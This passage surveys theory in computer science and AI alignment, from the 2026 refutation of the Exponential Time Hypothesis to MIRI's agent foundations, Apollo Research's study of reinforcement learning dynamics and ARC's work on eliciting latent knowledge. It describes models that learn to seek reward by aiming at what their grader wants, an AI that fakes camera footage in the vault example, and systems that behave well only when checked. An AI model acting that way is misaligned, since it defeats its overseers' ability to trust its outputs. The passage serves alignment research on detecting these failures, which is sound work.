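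One of Fortnow's commenters made the more telling point that neither side in 1996 had anticipated how much, and how soon, the web would matter to theory. If the committee had picked specific applications, it might well have missed the web, and probably machine learning too. But theorists with close contacts outside theory would have been better placed to notice when such things became important. This favours the contact that the committee asked for over a fixed list of targets.

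### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the field lost the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption theorists had built on since Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

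Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm as, apart from a much smaller factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The difference is tiny at any realistic size. The exponent is three quarters of n when n is 2^64, and falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden by the O. Anthropic published a separate refutation, and theorists soon found simpler proofs. Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

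The refutation removed support from several kinds of "if" theorem. Some concerned problems that seem to need exhaustive search, such as deciding whether, among n people, there are k who all know one another. Checking every group of k takes roughly n^k steps, and if ETH were true, no algorithm could do fundamentally better as k grows. Other theorems concerned problems that computers already solve fairly quickly, and assumed a stronger version of the hypothesis, which the refutation also disproved.

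An example is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Aaronson (2015), in *FCRC Highlights*, notes that it is used to compare DNA and that the standard algorithm, which takes about n² steps on strings of length n, is already too slow for many applications. The stronger hypothesis implied that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2.

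These conclusions may still be true, but they need new arguments. The new algorithm has no bearing on P versus NP and gives no improvement for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

Closer ties to applications would probably not have exposed the dependence earlier, since the theorists had never hidden it and each theorem began with "if". In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi published a letter on the "moral hazard" of such assumptions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the letter mainly criticised press reports that oversold theory, such as by announcing that nobody could improve the algorithm for edit distance. Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger hypothesis but thought a disproof unlikely in the near future, a prediction that held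 for ten years.

The evidence for ETH had always been thin. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier that list little in its favour beyond many people's failure to find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. The belief that P differs from NP is better supported, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Gasarch wanted a comparable theorem to support ETH but doubted that one was possible.

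Practical users could hardly have helped to refute ETH. Engineers solve huge problems of this kind when they check chip designs, but those problems are often easy, and ETH concerns the hardest ones as n grows without limit. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, which is far too many to test in an experiment. Condon and colleagues had acknowledged in 1996 that experiments cannot verify lower bounds, which are claims that no algorithm can be faster than some limit.

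Users might still have changed what theorists assumed. Gasarch describes another conjecture disproved that month, about finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Theorists had believed that no algorithm could get the exponent of n in the running time below 2, but Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, ignoring constants, this saves less than 2 percent of the work. A programmer who had taken the conjecture as advice not to expect a large speedup would have lost almost nothing. A practical user would have had good reason to ask for a conjecture with a margin, such as one that no algorithm gets the exponent far below 2.

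Gasarch now proposes a replacement assumption, that the exponent cannot fall below 1.5, and jokes that it will hold until an AI system reaches 1.499999. Koblitz and Menezes distrust this kind of replacement in cryptography, though a wide margin at least makes the new assumption weaker than the old one.

A determined search within theory itself refuted the hypothesis. AI companies had been giving their models large numbers of open problems. Three weeks before the refutation, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of them, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, another assumption that theorists relied on. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI had tried. Assumptions like ETH need people or machines to try hard to break them, and few applications outside cryptography supply such people or machines.

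### How far the case carries over to alignment

Goldreich and Wigderson could tell theorists to follow the field's intrinsic goals because theorists largely agreed on what those were. P versus NP has a precise statement, and experts can recognise progress on nearby problems even when they foresee no application. Alignment theorists agree much less on what their central problem is or what a solution would look like, so if they are advised to pursue the deepest questions, they still have to decide which those are. A target application can help them agree on a problem, but it may be the wrong one.

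Theoretical computer science also had no deadline. Zero-knowledge proofs took 31 years to reach large numbers of users, and the delay did little harm. If developers take 31 years to adopt an essential proof about supervising powerful AI systems, it will probably be too late. AI models that prove theorems quickly may shorten the theoretical part of that delay, but they may do less to shorten the part that Goldreich and Wigderson emphasised, the labour of turning an idea into something that works in practice.

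Their argument about talent applies almost unchanged to alignment, which needs theorists who could work on other things, many of whom would rather have a clear mathematical problem than an assignment. In its list of problems for complexity theorists, UK AISI tries to satisfy both sides of the 1996 dispute. It starts from an application but states the problems so that a theorist can work on them without leaving the field. This is easier now partly because an earlier generation worked out interactive proofs.

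## Agent foundations: alignment theory without a target system

UK AISI started from interactive proofs, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believed that no field had yet developed the concepts people would need to align an AI system smarter than themselves. Its researchers set out to develop them without tying the work to any particular kind of AI. Critics have asked ever since how anyone could tell whether the work was succeeding.

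### Highly reliable agent design

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the alignment problem into three challenges. Designers need an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, a way to specify good goals, and some assurance that the agent will help them correct their mistakes. Reliability offered MIRI the most questions it could already work on, and MIRI called this part of the programme "highly reliable agent design".

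Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing could ever be enough. They described an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this design. A system more intelligent than its designers could find much stranger solutions. Designers therefore need to understand exactly what problem the system should solve, and why they should expect this system to solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system works before it exists, but theorists can already work on stating the problem.

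Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, whereas no chess position dictates the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal way to play, which is to follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and work backwards to the best choice. No computer can search every sequence, but a programmer who understands the ideal method can say what a practical shortcut approximates.

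Agent foundations researchers chose problems they expected almost any advanced AI to raise, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They left out topics that other researchers already covered, topics that would help people build powerful AI without helping them align it, and topics that people could safely hand over to AI systems.

### Logical uncertainty

One of the chosen problems was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The definition of π settles all its digits, so in standard probability theory the probability that a particular distant digit is a 7 must be 0 or 1. Yet someone without time to compute the digit should put the probability at about 1 in 10. A computer is in the same position when it has the facts but not the time to work out all their consequences.

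A bet shows why the standard theory is so strict. Suppose that statement A implies statement B, and that someone sells and buys tickets on each, which pay 1 if the statement is true. The price is 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B. A trader sells a ticket on A, buys one on B and keeps the difference of 0.30. If A is true, so is B, and the two payments cancel. If only B is true, the trader collects another 1. If both are false, nobody pays anything. The trader gains at least 0.30 in every case, and the only way to rule out such losses is to keep

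P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B.

But nobody can obey this rule for all statements without having found every proof.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a weaker rule. They imagined an algorithm that publishes a price for every mathematical statement each day, while a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs. The prices are good enough if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. If the algorithm always charged 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next digit of π is a 7, a trader could keep selling tickets before anyone had time to compute the digit, and gain about 0.10 per ticket on average. To satisfy the rule, the price has to fall towards 0.10, assuming that no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm satisfying this rule exists, and called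 it a logical inductor.

The definition resembles a game from cryptography, with traders in place of attackers. Like the early security theorems, it is asymptotic, so it does not limit how long the prices can take to become good. The algorithm in the proof is far too slow to use. As mathematics, the result was a clear success, and the theorists did not need to know what future AI systems would look like.

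Its contribution to safety is harder to judge. A cryptographer can compare the attacker in a theorem with people who attack real systems, but AI developers don't build systems that quote prices for mathematical statements, so there is no obvious real system to check the theory against.

### The rocket analogy

MIRI's best-known defence of this approach is *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The characters want to reach the Moon but have no theory of gravity or orbits. Some of them study how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth forever. The cannonball isn't their goal, but until they understand how it could stay in orbit, they can't say what it would mean to aim a rocket at the Moon. It is therefore too early to ask which rocket they have in mind.

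MIRI calls this kind of progress "deconfusion". In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) give the historical examples of infinity and electromagnetism, which people were once thoroughly confused about and later learned to reason about coherently. MIRI's researchers expected the same to happen with agency and thought people could speed it up by working on the confusion directly.

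The analogy explains well why a theorem about an object that nobody will build might be useful. It is weaker as evidence that agency needs this kind of theory, because it depends on one compact set of laws governing all the relevant cases. Every rocket obeys Newton's laws, but there may be no equally compact theory that covers every AI system. Newton also had detailed records of how the planets move, whereas MIRI's theorists had no observations of superintelligent systems and did not expect any until it was too late.

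### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a MIRI funder now called Coefficient Giving. Dewey and colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's programme, but found none that was both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) instead works from a simpler case, which is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough, that designers who lack a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic.

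Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaints about existing theories. One such theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It gives simpler worlds more weight, halving a world's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program for it. AIXI exchanges signals with the world it reasons about but stands outside it. MIRI wanted a theory in which the agent is part of the world, as a real computer is.

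But Dewey could not find a case where anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had said that AIXI inspired their work, which is a much smaller benefit than the one MIRI expected. The ideal might also be so demanding that any practical approximation loses the properties that made the ideal attractive. Someone might correctly describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal reasoner and still learn nothing about how the network fails.

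Dewey's other worry was that few AI researchers had become advocates. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviews were mostly unfavourable, but they were thoughtful and described the papers accurately, so Dewey did not think poor communication explained the result. One counterexample was MIRI's work on decision theory, which Dewey considered a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

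For these reasons, Dewey was about 20 percent confident that a mature version of the work would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. That confidence fell to about 10 percent once Dewey accounted for other research, especially on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. On a simple reading, Dewey thought other research would make MIRI's work unnecessary in about half the cases where that work would otherwise have helped.

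A programme with a 10 percent chance of success can still be worth funding. If a funder supported ten such programmes with independent chances, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Dewey wanted to support some of the work because few others would, and thought that MIRI was already about the right size to show whether it deserved more support.

One reader objected that the alternative looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Paul Christiano, who had proposed it, replied that it was easier to criticise because it was concrete, having reached the stage of pseudocode and code. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which does name applications for its theory.

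### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied in a comment on Dewey's assessment that he did not expect most flaws in an advanced AI system to cause a catastrophe. He thought that usually the system would not work, or its misalignment would be obvious. He worried about choices that look small early in the design and are very hard to correct later. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security holes more than forty years later.

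Soares feared that AI developers would lock themselves into a design before they had a theory. This is the reverse of what happened at ICOT, where planners committed themselves to a theory too early. Both can happen, but Soares's remedy works only if the theory arrives before the design and applies to it.

Soares also thought AIXI was a poor example of useful theory, because it combined ideas the field already had. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples. Bayesian reasoning helps machine learning researchers justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. MIRI chose that problem because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to cope with logical uncertainty, not because it had pictured a specific accident.

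Dewey asked how this fitted with Soares's remark that MIRI often thinks about foreseeable failures. MIRI answered that such failures inform all its research decisions, but that a basic problem rarely corresponds to just one of them. A better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, might help a little with deception, unstable goals and much else. That is plausible, but it makes the programme very hard to evaluate, because finding no benefit in one area would not contradict the expectation of small benefits across many.

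### Four cases for the same work

People defended the programme for different reasons, which was part of the trouble. Rice and Manheim separated four cases for it, listed below with an example of what would count against each.

| Case | What the work should achieve | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that helps with safety | Years of results that no safety researcher uses |
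| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Someone aligns an advanced AI without them |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | A proof that no such design can exist |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts any AI, however its developers built it | An AI that behaves quite differently from the prediction |

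Rice and Manheim express the difference between precise specification and prediction in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict the AI system x. Precise specification needs a theory under which P(x) is true for some x (∃x P(x)), while prediction needs P(x) to be true for every x (∀x P(x)). Prediction is far more ambitious, and computability theory rules out its most literal version, because no procedure can correctly predict the behaviour of every possible program. Rough predictions about the systems people build might still be possible.

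Prediction is also the easiest of the four cases to refute, since one clear counterexample would be enough. Deconfusion is the hardest, because it concerns the researchers' own understanding and requires no final theory. Someone who feels less confused might have grown used to a mistaken idea. The claim that alignment is impossible without deconfusion could in principle be refuted, but only by aligning an advanced AI without it.

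Rice and Manheim also count the steps between a theory and its use, because every step adds an assumption. Suppose a theory of ideal agents has to apply to machine learning in general, then to the particular system that developers build, and then to the decision whether to run it. If each step has a 70 percent chance of holding, all three hold only about a third of the time. A theorist with a target application still depends on these steps, but has to list them.

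### How MIRI changed course

In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions that involved more programming, and it stopped publishing most of its results. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that these directions had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed before someone built superintelligent AI, so they wanted governments to stop anyone from building it. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year, and some of its members continued the work independently.

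The pessimism may be much older. One commenter on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, takes Yudkowsky's remark "I did my crying in 2015" to mean that he realised then that superintelligence would arrive before anyone knew how to align it. Another recalls that MIRI spent years planning to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team.

If that recollection is right, MIRI was once the work's intended user. Precise specification makes most sense for a team that will build the AI and can choose a design to suit its theory. When it became clear that large companies would build it first by training neural networks, the theory had to be useful to people who had already chosen a design without it. A written deployment vision would have shown in about 2016 that the assumption that MIRI would build the AI was failing, though it would not have supplied a better plan.

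MIRI turned away from agent foundations because it expected to run out of time. A test might have prompted that decision earlier, but no experiment or proof showed that the approach was mistaken. The scientific question therefore remains open, and some researchers still think the approach is right.

### Altair's case against experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies something in the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical. Altair spends the day reading mathematics books, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems, and compares being asked for experiments to being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype".

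Altair thinks AI reverses the usual situation in science, where people observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, since they wrote the learning algorithms, and they need to work out how the resulting systems will behave. The answers follow from what people already know, just as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and creating one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair also thinks present AI models don't display the phenomenon in question, although experiments on them are useful for other safety research.

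The essay's examples support this argument less than they seem to. Altair notes that cosmologists built a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists had telescopes, and nuclear physicists spent years measuring how neutrons behave before they built a reactor. These fields show that people can do without one kind of experiment if they have plenty of other observations.

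Alan Turing's theory of computation is a better example, though Altair says that Turing developed it so that people could build better computers. Readers pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair welcomed the correction. This arguably helps the case for undirected theory, since Turing's work became enormously useful even though it had no target application. The work still had a test, because the problem was whether a certain kind of procedure exists, and Turing proved that it does not.

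### The objections, and what Altair conceded

In the longest reply under Altair's essay, a commenter argues that defenders of abstract theory are subject to the same selection effect that distorted Project Hindsight and TRACES, since most elegant mathematics never turns out to describe anything in the world. Turing's theory may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal version, and agency may not be another.

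Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate has to be weighed against the value of the successes. Thinking from first principles contributed a great deal to both relativity and information theory. The critic replied that a discarded hypothesis shows that experiments are working, because they have eliminated a mistake. Purely mathematical work has no similar way to eliminate a theory that is consistent but irrelevant. This seems right, and it is the main weakness of Altair's position.

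Other readers compared the field to string theory, whose distinctive predictions mostly concern energies that no experiment can reach. They suggested that agent foundations similarly avoids testing by studying idealised superintelligent systems. Altair called this a misconception, saying that the field aims to understand agency in general and that the finished theory should make "testable predictions about current and near-future systems".

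That is a large concession, and it is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that present models don't display the phenomenon. Altair's explanation is that there is no theory to test yet. After a little over three years, the work was still focused on finding the right concepts, and Altair would not be surprised if this took a few more years. Altair constantly worries about whether mathematical assumptions match reality, and objects only to the idea that running code would help at this stage.

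So the two sides differ mainly over how long a theory may go without a test. The critic has good reason to be impatient, because a theory of agency could be tested now on humans and current AI models. People behave like goal-directed agents in some ways and not in others, and a theory that couldn't distinguish the two would be unlikely to work for the first very powerful AI systems. Altair's request for time is reasonable for a new field, but it would be easier to accept if it came with a criterion for failure that applies before a theory exists. For example, it could count as failure if two research groups started from the same intuitions but kept arriving at definitions that conflict on simple cases.

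In the theory behind AIXI, data that short programs can produce are more probable than data that need long ones. One commenter had already predicted from this that a language model would forecast sequences drawn with these probabilities reasonably well, even without special training, and reported that it apparently does. The commenter called the evidence very loose, and many other theories of learning might predict the same thing. But the example shows that a researcher can get a testable claim out of this kind of mathematics without waiting for superintelligence.

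Another reason to look at data early is that, as with other complex systems, it can reveal regularities that nobody would have thought of without it. Biologists knew Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the ¾ power of its mass, long before theorists derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry resources around the body. Without the measurements, those theorists would hardly have known what to explain. Agency may have regularities of this kind too.

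### Two middle positions

Some people in the field accept that its practical use should guide which problems they choose, but not their daily work. They compare the field to climate science. Many climate scientists enter their field because they want to limit the harm from climate change, and may choose a problem for that reason. After that, they try to understand the climate, and journals don't judge their papers by whether they reduce emissions. Agent foundations researchers could likewise study how stable goals are, or whether a system can optimise strongly within fixed limits, and leave the question of what humans want to others.

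This division of labour resembles Pasteur's. Researchers don't have to justify every lemma by its use, but they must regularly ask whether the problem still matters. In climate science, measurements will correct a bad theory even if the scientists never think about its use. But if a theorist of agency puts off both measurement and the question of use, only other theorists can correct the work.

Orthogonal, a research organisation that Tamsin Leake co-founded in 2023, instead reasons backwards from a desired end state, a method known as backchaining. The end state is a powerful AI system pursuing a goal that is written entirely in mathematics and would make the world good if achieved. Orthogonal's researchers then ask what such a goal could look like.

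Leake's main proposal relies on a person who once received a question in a computer file and later saved an answer. The formal goal refers to the answer this person would have given if the file had contained a different question, such as what the AI should do. Theorists have to define mathematically which part of the physical world is the file, and what it means to replace its contents while leaving everything else the same. The calculation would be too long for the AI to carry out, so it would have to estimate the answer under logical uncertainty.

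Backchaining gives Orthogonal a reason to work on one problem before another, which MIRI's programme often lacked. But it also commits Orthogonal to AI systems that accept an explicit mathematical goal. Developers now shape their models' behaviour mainly through training on examples and feedback, and nobody knows how to make such a model pursue a formula. Orthogonal's plan therefore has a similar risk to ICOT's, because the mathematics could succeed while the rest of the industry builds systems that can't use it.

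### A testable theory of training

A theory can be testable without this kind of commitment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's successful attempts, which makes similar behaviour more likely. The researchers checked the framework against several models and training set-ups.

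Reward-seeking is a trait in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that instead of the intended task. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. As a simplified example, suppose that training rewards 10,000 attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind can be rewarded at most 1,000 times if there are 10 kinds, but at most 10 times if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could succeed on every task in both cases, so its advantage grows with variety.

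In the toy model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, provided that training was varied enough. The boundary between dominating and failing to do so was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, which indicates a power law. If the slope were −1, a trait a hundred times rarer would need a hundred times as much variety to dominate. Experimenters can test whether such a relationship holds in real models, and a sufficiently different result would refute that prediction.

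Apollo Research explained in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. It wanted to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and has published a separate post on its vision for this research. It hopes to use what it learns to design better interventions, but the framework does not depend on any account of who would run a future system or with what safeguards. Researchers judge the framework by whether it correctly describes how traits spread, which they could do even if they disagreed about every plan for deploying AI.

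New evidence can also challenge this kind of work quickly, which is a point in its favour. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI reported that as reinforcement learning progressed, versions of one OpenAI model increasingly sided with what they believed their grader wanted. By early December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) had tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and had not found the effect. This was a single replication on a different model, done during a training course, and it did not test the new framework. The effect may depend on how developers train a model. Still, an outsider needed only a few months and a public model to raise the question, whereas people have argued about MIRI's programme for more than a decade without an agreed test.

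Apollo's theorists can do this because the process they describe already exists. Their framework could lose much of its value if developers stopped using reinforcement learning, while a correct general theory of agency would still apply. Anyone who expects training methods to change completely soon has a reason to prefer Altair's approach, but will have to wait longer to find out whether it works. Richard Ngo, once a sceptic about exact theories of rationality, now defends this kind of open-ended science.

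### What changes when AI systems can prove theorems

In March 2026, researchers discussed using AI for this work in *AI for Agent Foundations etc*. They said models often wrote useful code and could occasionally complete a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything novel. Two months later, Kearns and Roth (2026) reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools could turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. By the end of October, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and solved hundreds of other open problems, so the March judgement is out of date, at least for problems that someone has already stated precisely.

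Altair's difficulty is in deciding what to state, before the proving starts. Unlike many open problems in complexity theory, the question "What is an agent?" is not precise enough to give to a machine as it stands. A system that is excellent at proving theorems may still need people to tell it which definitions are worth studying. Agent foundations could therefore benefit less than other theoretical fields until AI systems also become good at finding concepts.

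Proofs that take little effort to produce could still help theorists reject bad concepts. Someone who proposes a definition of an agent could ask an AI system to prove that it includes an ordinary rock, or that it excludes a person who sometimes changes their mind. If either proof succeeds, the definition probably needs revision. Finding such a flaw might once have taken a theorist months. The field would then have something like a regular test that needs no experiments, though the test can only compare a definition with people's intuitions, which may be wrong about unfamiliar kinds of mind.

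The same tools bear on MIRI's rule of leaving out work that people could safely delegate to machines. Soares and Fallenstein warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. Their example was asking a machine for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim before anyone had worked out probability theory. Proofs are now fairly safe to delegate, because a simple program can check each step even if nobody trusts the system that wrote them. But no program can check that a formal definition of "aligned" captures what people mean by it, so definitions aren't safe to delegate in the same way. An unreliable AI system, or one with aims of its own, could supply many correct theorems about a definition that is wrong in a way its users haven't noticed.

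## The Alignment Research Center: naming a use and working back to the mathematics

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, starts from an accident it wants to prevent and works back to the mathematics it would need. A theorist who starts from a definition of agency may take years to discover that the definition is wrong. ARC's approach has given it grounds to pass over some methods, including one that performed best in its own experiment. But the group took about four years to find a test of whether it was making progress on the mathematics.

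### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Someone could make the footage look good by putting a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. The footage would not show that the diamond was gone, but the predictor may well contain that information, because modelling the room helps it predict the next frame.

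ARC wanted to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Training could produce a reporter that translates the information in that internal state into plain language, but it could also produce one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Case | What the predictor knows | What the footage shows | Answer from the translator | Answer from the human simulator |
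|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond present | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Diamond gone | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft with a picture over the camera | Diamond gone | Diamond | No | Yes |

Developers can correctly label only the first two cases, because the picture in the third would fool them too. Both reporters get those two cases right, so more examples of that kind can't distinguish between the reporters.

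ARC's researchers looked for a solution by playing two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would still produce the wrong reporter. The builder might penalise complicated reporters, since a reporter that predicts a person's beliefs seems to need a model of a whole human mind. The breaker answers that the predictor may use concepts so foreign to people that a reporter that translates them would be even more complicated. If the builder then gives the human labellers help from other AI systems, the breaker describes a form of tampering that those systems also miss.

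A counterexample only has to be possible, so a proposal that survives this process ought to work even if the facts about future AI turn out to be unfavorable. The process can also eliminate an idea in an afternoon, which agent foundations researchers have found hard to do. But a cryptographer's definition specifies exactly what the attacker can do, whereas ARC's breaker needs only a story that colleagues find plausible. Two groups could therefore disagree about whether a proposal has failed, and a strict breaker could reject a method that would work well in practice.

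The intended use was clear. In a talk whose abstract appears in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that getting at this hidden knowledge would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in straightforward cases. It was much less clear what to try on a real model. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors stated the problem formally, using diagrams of cause and influence, more than four years after ARC posed it.

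### Estimates without proofs

ARC came to think it needed a mathematical account of explanation. If an algorithm could represent why the cameras normally show a diamond, it might detect when they showed one for some other reason. A proof would be the ideal explanation, but nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying "heuristic estimators" instead. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and some arguments about it, returns a best guess, and revises the guess when it receives a better argument.

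The guesses rest on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians use it to estimate how often a number n and its neighbour n + 2 are both prime. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime, or 7.2 percent. If the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime with probability

0.0724 × 0.0724 ≈ 0.0052.

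But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Half of all numbers are odd, and odd numbers are prime twice as often as numbers in general, so a better estimate is

½ × 0.1448 × 0.1448 ≈ 0.0105.

Multiples of 3 add another connection. Neither number is a multiple of 3 in one third of cases, but if the two were independent, the fraction would be ⅔ × ⅔, or four ninths. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by three quarters, which gives 0.0079. The same kind of correction for every larger prime brings it to about 0.0069, which agrees well with actual counts. Mathematicians have trusted estimates like this for a century without a proof that there are infinitely many such pairs.

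An estimator of this kind uses evidence very differently from how a statistician does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network for which a simple argument suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. If there are about a million possible inputs, ARC's estimator would return only 0.0001 (100 in a million), because it has no argument connecting those 100 inputs to the rest. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

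This looks perverse for an ordinary network but makes more sense for an AI system that might behave well only when people are checking, since its good behaviour on the tested inputs would then be a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network in this way. ARC has no formal definition of the word, which is awkward for a theory that depends on it.

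### Two uses for an explanation

The first use is mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would find an explanation for a model's good behaviour on inputs they trust, then check whether the same explanation covers each new output. In the vault, the usual explanation for the footage involves a diamond reflecting light into a lens. If someone put a picture over the lens, that explanation would no longer apply, and the detector could raise an alarm even though the footage looked normal. It would also have to avoid false alarms when something new but harmless happened, such as a guard changing a light bulb.

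The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided this plan into formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output happened because of one. ARC expected significant progress on formalising and checking within six months, and saw finding explanations as the main technical risk. The forecast was too optimistic about checking. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture. Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan, and work on it is mostly deferred.

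The other use is to estimate the probability of a rare and very bad output. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a billion requests. A developer who tests it on a million random requests will see nothing wrong 99.9 percent of the time, since

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999.

A million clean tests would be about as likely if the true failure rate were one in 10²⁰ instead of one in a billion. With 95 percent confidence, they show only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. At one in a billion, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. To measure that rate to within about 10 percent, the developer would need roughly 100 failures, which would take about 100 billion tests.

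An explanation could shorten this enormously. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. A few million samples are enough to estimate each probability roughly, and multiplying the three gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to measure directly. But if the conditions weren't independent and two of them always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher. Anyone relying on a low estimate therefore has good reason to look hard for connections between the conditions.

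### The 2024 experiment on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. A language model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters and jumbled Spanish, and asked how often a given token would get the highest score.

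To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

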